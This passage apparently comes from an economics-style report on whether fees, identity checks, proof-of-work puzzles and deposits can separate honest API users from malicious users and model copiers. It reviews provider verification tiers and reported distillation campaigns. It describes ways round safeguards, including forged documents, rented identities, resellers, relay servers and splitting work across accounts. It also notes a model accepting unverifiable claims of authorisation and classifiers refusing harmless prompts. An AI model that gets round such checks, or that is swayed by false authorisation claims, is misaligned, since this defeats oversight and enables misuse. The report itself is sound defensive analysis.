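Companies sometimes accept these errors deliberately. Anthropic says that it gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks, and that its classifiers will still block some harmless work, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch.

Refusals often come from a separate classifier rather than the model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, a classifier stopped 17.4% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself declined another 6.2%. Training the model to be less cautious would leave nearly three quarters of those refusals in place.

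## Can prices or identity checks separate the two types?

A service that learns little about users from their queries can charge for full access or require proof of identity. Either measure separates the types only if full access is worth the price or the identity check to honest users but not to malicious ones. The same single-crossing logic applied when the requirement was days under a low cap rather than money or documents.

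### Why a single fee fails

In the game where users continue or leave, an honest user valued full answers 1.5 more than restricted ones, and a malicious user valued them 3 more than leaving. A fee costs both types the same. It must exceed 3 to deter malicious users, but no honest user will pay more than 1.5. A fee of 2 would be worst, because honest users would keep the free restricted answers and only malicious users would pay.

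A flat fee drives out the users who value access least. It might therefore discourage petty spammers without driving away a retailer whose business depends on the service, but it is unlikely to discourage a laboratory that hopes to save the cost of developing its own model.

A fee too low to deter anybody can still change what the service does. Suppose the prior probability that a user is honest is 0.6 and the fee is 1.4. The service then gains 2.4 when it fully answers an honest user and loses 2.6 when it fully answers a malicious one. The fee lowers the cutoff for full answers from 0.8 to 0.52, so the service answers everyone fully and earns an average of 0.4 per user instead of nothing. Malicious users get 2.6 instead of 1, while honest users get 0.6, down from 0.875 without the fee. The fee revenue also does not help outsiders whom the malicious users harm.

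### Making false identities expensive

Suppose the service gives full answers only to verified users. Proving a real identity lowers an honest user's payoff by 0.5, through time and lost privacy, while forging a convincing one lowers a malicious user's payoff by 3.5. Honest users still gain 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 by verifying, but malicious users would lose 0.5 overall, so they leave and the types separate.

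At a prior of 0.6 that a user is honest, compulsory verification raises honest users' payoff from 0.875 to 1.5 and the service's payoff per user from 0 to 0.6. At a prior of 0.95, honest users already get full answers without a check. Per 100 users, compulsory verification then raises the service's total payoff by 20 and lowers the honest users' total by 47.5. The service may therefore want a check that reduces the combined payoff of the service and its honest users, though preventing harm to outsiders could still justify one.

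An imperfect check can also help. If a false identity costs 2, some malicious users buy one. The equilibrium at a prior of 0.6 is again semi-separating, with 37.5% of malicious users staying, but the service can give full answers to three in four verified users, up from one in four. Honest users get 1.125 after paying for verification. If a false identity costs less than about 1.33, however, honest users would be better off with no check.

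### Making malicious users pay several times

A fee can also separate the two types if detection forces malicious users to pay it repeatedly. Suppose an account costs 1.2 and the service blocks a copier's accounts so quickly that the copier needs three. The copier then pays 3.6 for access worth 3, while an honest user pays 1.2 for access worth 1.5. If the copier needed only two accounts, the total would be 2.4 and the copier would still profit.

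If a copier can buy as many accounts as it wants, the fee must exceed the value of what it can take from each account before the service blocks it. In the example, each account yields answers worth 1, so the copier loses 0.2 per account whether it buys three or 3,000. If each yielded answers worth 1.3, the copier would profit from every account.

Careful behaviour raises that value. In the earlier monitoring example, a more careful copier collected nearly five times as many wanted answers before reaching even odds. A fee that deterred the careless copier might not deter the careful one, unless the filler queries cost enough to offset the extra value. New accounts must also be expensive to create. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of resellers' networks: "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place."

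False alarms also make honest users pay again. Suppose the service wrongly blocks one in five honest accounts before their owners get any use from them, and the owners buy a replacement each time. Honest users then need 1.25 accounts on average. At a price of 1.2 per account, they pay an average of 1.5, which equals the entire value of full access.

A deposit targets the cost at malicious users more precisely. Suppose each user deposits 4, and the service keeps the deposits of 90% of malicious users and 2% of honest ones. The expected cost is 3.6 for a malicious user and 0.08 for an honest one. Honest users would have to trust the service, though, because it profits from every deposit it keeps.

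### Proof of work

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed making a user's computer spend time solving a puzzle before the user can read an answer. The puzzles get harder if the user's queries reveal an unusual amount about the model.

The puzzle comes from HashCash, a scheme also used in bitcoin. A hash function turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The user's computer must find an ending for a given text that makes the hash begin with *k* zeros. This takes 2^*k* attempts on average, or about a million when *k* is 20, but the service can check the solution by computing one hash.

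The service estimates how much each answer reveals about its training data by training 50 to 250 "teacher" models on that data and having them vote on the answer. The answer reveals little if nearly all the teachers agree, and more if they disagree. The service adds up these estimates for each user and compares the total with what it would expect from an honest user after the same number of queries. The puzzle time grows by 0.75% for each unit of difference, so it doubles about every 93 units.

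Dziedzic and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers, for handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows how many times longer the queries took with the puzzles than without them.

| User | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Copier with suitable images | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Copier with unrelated images | 289 | 40 | 161 |
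| Copier with synthetic images | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

The second row shows the problem, because a copier who had the right kind of images waited no longer than an honest user and made the best copies. On CIFAR-10, that copier's model reached 91.7% accuracy with 8,000 queries, while one trained on 9,000 queries with unrelated photographs reached 64%. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that a copier may be unable to collect suitable images. If a copier can collect them, the two types pool, and the puzzle only makes everyone wait longer.

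Even the 289-fold slowdown amounted to less than six hours of computing, which a determined copier could easily manage. Because puzzle length grows exponentially with an account's excess, a copier can also reduce the computing by splitting the work across accounts. By the formula, an account with an excess of 1,000 would face a puzzle about 1,760 times as long as an account with none, while ten accounts with an excess of 100 each would face puzzles only about twice as long. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle difficulty separately for each query to prevent this, but left it for future work.

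They also accept that users with faster computers solve the puzzles sooner, which favours a well-funded laboratory over a small business. Unlike a fee, the work earns the service nothing, so it resembles the wasted schooling in Spence's job-market model. The method would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because the teacher models vote among a fixed set of labels, whereas a chatbot can word an answer in countless ways. Training dozens of large language models just to decide how hard the puzzles should be would also be very expensive.

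### Identity checks in late 2026

By 2026 the large providers were using identity checks to control access to their most sensitive capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as shifting from restricting what its models can do to verifying who uses them.

OpenAI's basic check covers ordinary accounts. According to *API Organization Verification*, the company may require proof of identity, business details or both before it opens certain models and features. An individual shows a physical government ID and sometimes takes a selfie. A business gives its legal name and address and, if asked, a registration or tax number. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so a copier who wants three verified accounts needs three people. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) shows that the scheme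 has limited the reuse of IDs since its launch.

Anthropic asks for similar documents, but only selectively. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. Most honest users therefore don't have to provide them.

OpenAI has replaced Trusted Access for Cyber, its earlier scheme for security work, with two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue, but individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract does not by itself guarantee access. Individual members of the earlier scheme had to pass a government ID check. From 1 September 2026 they also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anyone without one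 went back to standard access.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so price does not separate the users. Most Claude applications pass flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that flagged cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8.

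Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access for security work that include Mythos 5.2. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier, although the launch announcement refers to organisations.

| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants provide | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or trust information, planned work | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol |
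| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same kinds of information, reviewed for a higher tier | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of work, basic account security | Defensive work such as malware analysis |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of a real testing team, background checks, stricter security | Authorised attacks on systems to test them |
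| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, with a review involving the US government | The most dangerous techniques, for example on power grids |

Some requirements are harder for malicious users to meet than for legitimate ones, such as the evidence needed for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent client reference, contract or report. An established firm already meets these requirements, but a malicious group would have to wait a year or buy an existing company, and then find qualified people to join it.

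It is much easier for a user to simply claim authorisation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Because the model may accept a false claim, the service has to check who may use it before giving them access.

These tiers do little against model extraction. Someone copying a model can get well-reasoned answers about sales figures from an ordinary account, and dangerous security techniques would add little to the copied model. The basic account checks are the only obstacle, and users who fail OpenAI's check keep whatever access they already had.

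### Do the checks work?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their requirements in detail, but the descriptions do not include how many malicious applicants they reject or mistakenly approve. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can estimate how far approval should raise π.

In a published comparison on scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point difference suggests that an unverified scientist loses little on this set of research tasks, but it does not measure whether an impostor could pass the check. The gap could be much wider on the cybersecurity tests, for which Anthropic lists Mythos scores but no Fable scores.

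The black market gives some indirect evidence. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes Chinese sellers who use synthetic documents and stand-in account holders to get past Claude's identity checks. Nobody would pay for a stand-in if the checks were easy to pass without one, so the checks must raise the cost of a false account. But to deter a buyer, the added cost must exceed what the account is worth to them, and the existence of the trade suggests that for some buyers it does not.

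### Rented identities and stolen accounts

A stand-in is harder to stop than a forger because the document is real, the face in the selfie matches it, and verification costs the stand-in no more than it costs an honest customer. If that cost is 0.5, competition between sellers could push the rent down to 0.5 plus whatever stand-ins charge for the risk. That could easily be below 1.33, the threshold at which the check in the example stops helping honest users.

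Limiting each person to one account makes stand-ins scarcer, and banning an account denies its owner future access. Neither measure deters a stand-in who has only one identity to rent and never wanted to use the service. Legal penalties might deter them, if the authorities can reach them.

Providers have better defences against theft. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys in that tier. A seven-day limit would have ended the three-week key theft described earlier within a week, unless the attacker could also steal the next key. OpenAI's physical passkeys similarly make it harder to take over a member's account remotely, but they cannot prevent the owner from willingly handing it over.

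### Resellers

A reseller passes verification once and then serves many customers. If a false identity costs 3.5 and ten customers share it, each pays 0.35, less than an honest user pays to verify. The service learns who the reseller is but nothing about the customers. Resellers operate quite openly. In The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of a Beijing office building says that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude.

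OpenAI forbids Daybreak members from reselling or relaying access. Anthropic requires an approved security firm to get a separate approval before using its models for clients. In the usual arrangement, clients receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never send prompts or see the raw answers. A client who wants help with an attack must then get the request past staff who could lose the firm its access by fulfilling it.

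Rules like these constrain only resellers who want to keep their approval. Against the others, the service has to limit how much one identity can do. If each account can send only as many queries as a typical customer needs, ten hidden customers need ten identities, and sharing doesn't reduce that number. But honest customers with large workloads then need exemptions, and resellers will most want the exempt accounts. Seat limits protect less well, because one approved person can relay requests from any number of others.

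Governments can also make reselling access harder. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) argues that Washington already has the tools to pursue the resellers. Their customers are harder to pursue because relay servers can hide who is making the requests, as Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*.

### Insiders

The service approves an organisation, but the organisation's employees send the queries. If each approved user independently has a one in a thousand chance of being malicious, a team of 75 has about a 7% chance of including at least one malicious user, and a team of 25 has about a 2.5% chance. This is a reason to limit the number of users, as Anthropic does in its two higher tiers. Anthropic also requires these organisations to confirm that they run background checks, use company-controlled devices and add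 only members of the team named in the application.

These measures depend partly on the organisation's own word, so Anthropic keeps records of members' queries to watch for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. It may also withdraw access at any time. An insider who behaves normally will still look honest until the day of an attack. Verification reduces the number of malicious users the service has to detect, but does not replace monitoring.

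### Privacy

For some honest users, the cost of showing a passport may be far higher than the 0.5 in the example. Someone investigating a government's surveillance has good reason to avoid linking their legal name to their queries. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported worries that the data could be used for other purposes, which Anthropic denies.

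Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view the records when needed, such as in an appeal, but it does not copy the images or train models on identity data. This leaves fewer places from which the images could leak. Anthropic also normally keeps Mythos queries for 30 days, which raises a separate concern, especially for companies whose queries describe weaknesses in their own systems. It plans to let eligible customers keep that data on their own infrastructure while automated monitoring continues.

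### Honest users who cannot prove who they are

Some honest users are willing to verify their identity but cannot. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer describes trying to verify an OpenAI organisation with a Taiwanese ID card. The card was in Chinese and the account name was in English, so the system reported a mismatch and locked. The developer then had a passport that matched the account but no way to submit it. In *Organization Verification Policy*, another user asks whether people with Russian documents are ineligible wherever they live. Under dalisoft's (2025) post *Organization could not be verified*, OpenAI's forum lists several other threads about failed verification, one of which had 6,360 views by October 2025. We cannot tell from these complaints how common the problem is.

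Exclusion also affects what the service should believe about unverified users. Suppose the prior is 0.95, and 5% of honest users and all malicious users fail to verify. Out of 1,000 users, 47.5 honest users and 50 malicious users are then unverified, so π for an unverified user is about 0.49. The service should restrict all unverified users, even though almost half are honest. As the share of honest users who verify rises, π for the unverified falls further.

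With the payoffs used here and a prior of 0.95, the service does better by requiring a check than by answering everybody, as long as fewer than 21% of honest users fail it. The payoff of those who fail drops from 2 to 0.5, but in this model the service has no reason to help them unless their share reaches that threshold.

The providers' main reply is that people who fail do not lose all access. OpenAI lets them keep the access they already have, and Anthropic still lets applicants it turns down for security work use its general models. Anthropic also allows several attempts at an identity check, offers help from staff and lets rejected applicants for the security tiers try again after seven days. OpenAI states that nobody can manually override a result, so someone whose ID the software misread cannot ask staff to overturn it.

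More ways to qualify would also help. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest security tiers, whereas OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* covers only work that an institution has authorised, which excludes people who work alone. But malicious users will choose the route that costs least to fake. If a passport costs 3.5 to forge and a reference letter costs 1, accepting either one lowers the cost of a false identity from 3.5 to 1.

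Excluding honest people can also make malicious ones harder to find. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so an ordinary Chinese developer who wants it has to go to a reseller. The developer's fees help keep the reseller in business, and the developer's queries make it harder to spot any copier who uses the same accounts.

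## Do people, learning programs and real attackers behave as the models predict?

In the examples so far, users always work out what benefits them most and the service always works out what their behaviour means, but real users and services may not. Economists have tested signalling games on people since the 1980s, computer scientists have trained programs to play them, and AI companies have described copying campaigns they caught.

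### People in the laboratory

Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, ran 13 sessions with university students and with technical staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A computer network paired six people anonymously and at random in every round, so that each round was close to a one-off game. The sender in each pair learned their type, which was 1 or 2 with equal probability, and chose one of three messages. The receiver saw only the message and chose one of three actions. Everyone knew the payoffs, and each point was worth 25 cents. Most games lasted ten rounds.

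In two of the eight games, theory predicts a single outcome. In the game where that outcome was separating, the share of pairs reaching it rose from 68% in the first five rounds to 81% in rounds six to ten. In the game where it was pooling, the share rose from 56% to 76%.

Pooling was also incomplete, and messages revealed something about the sender's type, although in theory they should have revealed nothing. In the later rounds, 95% of type 2 senders sent the message that both types should have sent, but only 75% of type 1 senders did. Any other message therefore had an 83% chance of coming from type 1. Most of the type 1 senders who deviated tried a message that could have earned them 3 points instead of 2. Receivers gave the response these senders hoped for only about half the time, so on average they earned less than if they had sent the expected message.

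The other six games each had two pooling equilibria, one of which passed a stricter test than the other. The table shows how often pairs reached each equilibrium in rounds six to ten.

| Test that only one equilibrium passes | That equilibrium | The other equilibrium | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
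| Universal divinity | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Never a weak best response | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Stability | 56% | 6% | 38% |

The tests get stricter down the table. A sequential equilibrium requires only that the receiver's response to an unexpected message make sense under some belief. Universal divinity resembles D1. The last two tests come from economists Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens.

The intuitive criterion predicted play well, and more accurately as players gained experience. In one session that continued the game testing this criterion for 20 rounds, the equilibrium it selects accounted for 67% of play in the first five rounds and all play in the last ten. In a similar session for universal divinity, play never converged on one equilibrium, and the equilibrium that fails the test remained more common.

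Banks and colleagues report in the abstract of the published version that people select the more refined equilibria up to divinity. That summary is generous, given how unevenly the more refined equilibrium predicted behaviour. An equilibrium that passes a strict test also passes every milder one, so in all six games the more refined equilibrium passes all the tests. Always predicting that equilibrium would have been correct in about two thirds of the later rounds in the first two games, but only a third in the next three. Banks and colleagues make this point in the 1990 text and conclude that no refinement predicted well in every game.

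In the earlier examples, the argument that honest users would break a pool by holding back for six days depended on D1, and these results give little reason to expect real people to do that. The argument for eight days depended only on the intuitive criterion, so it has better support.

Even when pairs reached a pooling equilibrium much of the time, the two types of sender often chose different messages. Senders generally leaned towards the equilibrium that was better for their own type. In the game that tested the intuitive criterion, the equilibrium the criterion selects paid type 2 more and the other paid type 1 more. The selected equilibrium's message was chosen by 90% of type 2 senders and 50% of type 1 senders. Receivers followed the theory more closely, and mostly chose the equilibrium action after seeing an equilibrium message.

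### Why the starting point matters

Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, changed the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria. People reached the more refined equilibrium more often under some payoffs and the less refined one more often under others, although the refinements predict that these changes should not affect which equilibrium people reach. Brandts and Holt link this to how players adjusted their choices as they gained experience.

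An invented example shows how adjustment could lead a service to the wrong equilibrium. Suppose that before any policy exists, 20% of honest users and 60% of malicious users start slowly, perhaps because copiers like to test a service before they commit to it. A slow start then lowers π from its prior of 0.6 to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24) = 0.33. The service learns to restrict slow starters, so honest users learn not to start slowly. Under the intuitive criterion, the service should treat long restraint as proof of honesty, but no honest user has a reason to try it, and the service's data support its suspicion of slow starters.

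In a later experiment, companies knew their own value better than investors did. Before the investors bid, a company could "burn money" by paying for a signal that produced nothing. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* reports that the principle behind the intuitive criterion often predicted badly when another equilibrium was better for everybody. The equilibrium that emerged seemed to depend on how much a valuable company could earn by deviating and signalling successfully.

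That finding is relevant to the earlier example of graded access, where honest users gained 0.075 by leaving the pool but gave up about 0.04 to do so. Few customers would change their habits for a net gain of about 0.035, so the pool may well persist in practice.

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten little treasures of game theory and ten intuitive contradictions*, studied games that people played only once, including games with private information. In each game, people behaved much as theory predicts under one set of payoffs, but a change in the payoffs produced a large gap between theory and behaviour. An experiment that confirms a model at one set of payoffs is therefore weak evidence for how people will behave after a price rise or a new penalty.

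Copiers have much more at stake than 25 cents a point, and they have staff, software and months to practise. They should imitate honest users better than students imitated each other, so the laboratory results probably overstate how often copiers would reveal themselves. The dependence on starting points seems more likely to carry over, because even a careful copier and a careful service can get stuck in whichever equilibrium their first experiences led them to.

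### Programs that learn from their payoffs

Learning programs may be a better stand-in for both sides than students are, because copiers automate their queries and services tune their defences on data. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) had programs play games with two types, two signals and two responses. Each program repeatedly shifted its strategy in the direction that raised its payoff.

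The table compares four learning methods by the share of 50 runs, each from a random starting point, that ended very close to an equilibrium. Gradient ascent and mirror ascent are standard ways of adjusting a strategy step by step to raise its payoff. Optimistic mirror ascent adds a look-ahead to each step, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns from samples of play.

| Equilibria in the game | Gradient ascent | Mirror ascent | Optimistic mirror ascent | PPO |
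|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One pooling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One pooling and one separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several pooling | 82% | 82% | 84% | 98% |
| One semi-separating | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Most of the difference depends on whether an equilibrium is strict, meaning that each type has a single best signal and the receiver has a single best response to every signal. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that when an equilibrium uses every signal, play returns to it after small departures if and only if it is strict. Two of the methods, or close variants of them, will then reach it from any starting point near enough.

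Their formula for "near enough" depends on the rarest type. If the receiver's payoffs limit the distance, as they will when one type is rare enough, the guaranteed distance shrinks in proportion to that type's share, so it is fifty times shorter when 1% of users are malicious than when half are. The programs may still succeed from further away, as they did in the experiments, but the guarantee is weakest for a service with few malicious users, which sees little evidence about them.

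The perfect scores at the top of the table are less impressive than they look, because in those games each type prefers one signal however the receiver responds. In the games with one separating equilibrium, the two types prefer different signals, so a malicious user would have no reason to copy an honest one. In the games with one pooling equilibrium, both types prefer the same signal, so they behave alike without either imitating the other.

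The third row uses Spence's job market, which is a more serious test because a less productive worker wants to pass for a productive one. The programs reached an equilibrium in every run, but which one depended on the starting point. Their results are therefore no stronger evidence than those of Brandts and Holt's subjects that players settle on the refined equilibrium.

The semi-separating game is the closest to an API. It is based on the 1982 chain-store models, in which a tough firm always fights, as honest users always continued in the one-period game. Under three of the four methods, most runs had not settled when the experiment ended.

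The one-period game at a prior of 0.6 shows how this can happen. In equilibrium, 37.5% of malicious users continue and the service gives full answers 25% of the time. If the service instead gives full answers 40% of the time, continuing is worth 1.6 to a malicious user and leaving is worth 1, so more malicious users continue. Once 60% of them continue, π is 0.71 and the service cuts full answers, say to 10%. Continuing is then worth only 0.4, so malicious users leave. When only 20% of them remain, π has risen to 0.88, and the service gives full answers more often again.

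A service that keeps adjusting to last month's data may therefore see copying come in waves, even though the equilibrium is steady. The optimistic method avoided these waves in every two-type run. With four types, it still succeeded where the other methods failed, but much more slowly. Runs that started near the equilibrium took 6,033 to 10,630 steps, compared with a median of about 40 in the two-type game, and 18% of the runs from random starting points never reached the equilibrium.

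The programs also had better information than a service does. Every method except PPO calculated its exact expected payoff at every step. For the receiver, this requires knowing how each type behaves, so a service that never learns which users were malicious cannot do the calculation.

*Seq2Seq Mimic Games* (Leni, Levine and Quigley, 2018), an older experiment, gave imitation a more central role. Two small neural networks, called blue and red, sent messages to a third, the interrogator, which had to identify the sender of each message. Blue gained when the interrogator recognised it, and red gained when the interrogator mistook it for blue. The networks started with no language and invented their signals as they played.

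| Blue's and red's abilities | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical | Pooling |
| Blue can send longer messages | Separating |
| Red can send longer messages | Pooling |
| Red has half the standard network size | Separating |
| Blue has half the standard network size | Pooling |
| Blue has twice the standard network size | Pooling |
| Red has twice the standard network size | Pooling |

An advantage helped blue only if red could not copy the behaviour it made possible. When blue could send six symbols and red only five, blue learned to identify itself by using the extra length. Doubling blue's network from the standard size gave blue no such signal, because a standard red network could still copy blue's behaviour. When red had the advantage, it did not use it. This is similar to Spence's condition that a signal must be harder for one type to send than for the other, since here red could not send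 the signal at all.

Leni and colleagues report one outcome for each setting and no error rates, so their results are best read as demonstrations. The interrogator also learned the true source of every message after each round. On an API, the malicious user may be an AI laboratory with more computing power than nearly any honest customer. Its handicap is its need for useful answers, which greater ability does little to remove.

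### Copying campaigns that companies have reported

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its February 2026 report covered three laboratories, and by September the company was accusing seven, according to The Hacker News. The figures for Alibaba come from two news reports. The Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) describes an accusation that Anthropic made to two US senators in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later, larger count.

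| Accused company | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Part of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Part of about 24,000 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba, first count | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | About 25,000 | Over 28.8 million |
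| Alibaba, second count | May to July 2026 | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million |

The first Alibaba count averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would not stand out in a small business. At the peak in the second count, the accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or up to about 860 each.

The two counts also cover overlapping periods. If the first was complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July, an average of about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace just after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

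Links between accounts were important in exposing the campaigns. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts showed identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and that it used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the laboratory. It also says that the metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. This agrees with Khilar's finding that monitors catch almost nothing when they judge accounts one at a time, and that evidence from outside the queries helps a great deal.

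The contents of the queries also mattered. Anthropic describes huge volumes of queries concentrated in a few areas, with repetitive structures and a focus on whatever is most useful for training. In the signalling models' terms, these copiers did not pool completely, because they wanted answers in bulk and would have got too few by behaving exactly like a retailer.

When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This fits the timing in Gryglewicz and Kolb's model, where the seller is most tempted to stop mimicking when there is most to gain. But MiniMax was already harvesting answers before the release, so its switch shows that a copier responds quickly to the stakes, not that high stakes ended a period of mimicry.

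Some of the traffic may have been almost impossible to distinguish from honest use. ClawBeat (2026), summarising The Hacker News' story, says that some laboratories silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Those requests came from ordinary users with ordinary questions. The summary also mentions stolen credit cards, which would make any fee a weaker deterrent because somebody else was paying it.

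Anthropic responded to the first three campaigns with new classifiers and with tools that look for coordinated accounts. It shared technical evidence with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It also tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types fraudsters had exploited most often.

### Other companies and the accused

The pattern extends beyond Claude. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models, including GPT, Gemini and Grok, since late 2024. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that OpenAI has also complained of coordinated copying and works with Anthropic and Google on detection through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

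Whether a user counts as malicious depends partly on the service's own rules, which complicates any model with fixed types. According to the same Taiwanese report, OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they sell advanced AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which is legal. Anthropic refuses to serve foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A subsidiary of Alibaba could therefore be a legitimate customer of one service and a forbidden user of another while sending both the same queries.

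The accused companies have said little to help settle the matter. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusations when TechInformed published its account. Alibaba has taken legal action over its inclusion on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military links, but that is a separate dispute. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, since laboratories themselves routinely distil models.

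Anthropic is not neutral either, because it competes with the companies it accuses and its February report uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. But it offers more evidence than a statistical pattern. It says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched MiniMax's public product plans.

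The government advisory calls distillation the core of the six companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it, a stronger claim than Anthropic's figures can support. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how widespread the practice is in China's AI industry.

Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, so DeepSeek cannot have used either to train R1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These slips are a reason to be cautious about the rest of the lists, though they do not clear the companies.

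### The campaigns that nobody reports

A company's detection report can include only the users it detected. A copier who pools successfully looks like a customer, so they do not appear in the report no matter how many answers they collect.

Suppose a service catches 80% of careless campaigns and 5% of careful ones. If there are 100 of each, it catches 85, of which 80 are careless. Someone who read the reports would conclude that 94% of copiers are careless, when only half are. If the number of careful campaigns then tripled to 300, total copying would double, but the number of detected campaigns would rise only from 85 to 95.

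Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has identified, not typical misuse. The published cases are therefore a selection from the detected ones, which are a selection from all misuse.

Apart from one distillation campaign, none of the misuse cases in the same report involved the Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says these models have safeguards that greatly limit harmful cyber work. Malicious users may therefore have gone elsewhere, which would be separation, or they may have used the models so carefully that nobody noticed, which would be pooling. Fable had also been on the market for only about three of the nine months that the report covers. All three explanations would lead to few reported cases, so the low count is little evidence for either separation or pooling.

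The reports also lack the numbers that a model needs. Anthropic has not published its total number of accounts, and the predicted equilibrium depends on it. About 24,000 fraudulent accounts would be 24% of 100,000 accounts but 0.24% of ten million. In the one-period game, the first share puts the prior at 0.76, where the equilibrium is semi-separating. The second puts it above 0.99, where all malicious users pool. Anthropic has also not published a figure for the harm from a copied answer, and the copiers have not said what the answers were worth to them. Outsiders therefore cannot work out which equilibrium the theory predicts, so they cannot check whether it occurred.

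Companies that share information could roughly estimate how many campaigns they miss. Suppose one company finds 40 campaigns, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second company found half of the first company's campaigns, so if the two detect campaigns independently, its 30 should be about half of the total, or about 60. Together they have found 50, so they have missed about ten. The true number is probably higher, because a campaign that hides well from one company is likely to hide well from the other.

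Planted accounts give a more direct measurement. Khilar put copying accounts into the traffic and so could say what share of them a monitor missed. A service could do the same with its own test accounts and publish the results, including how often it blocked honest users by mistake. The results would give its detection rate only for the kinds of copying its testers had thought of.
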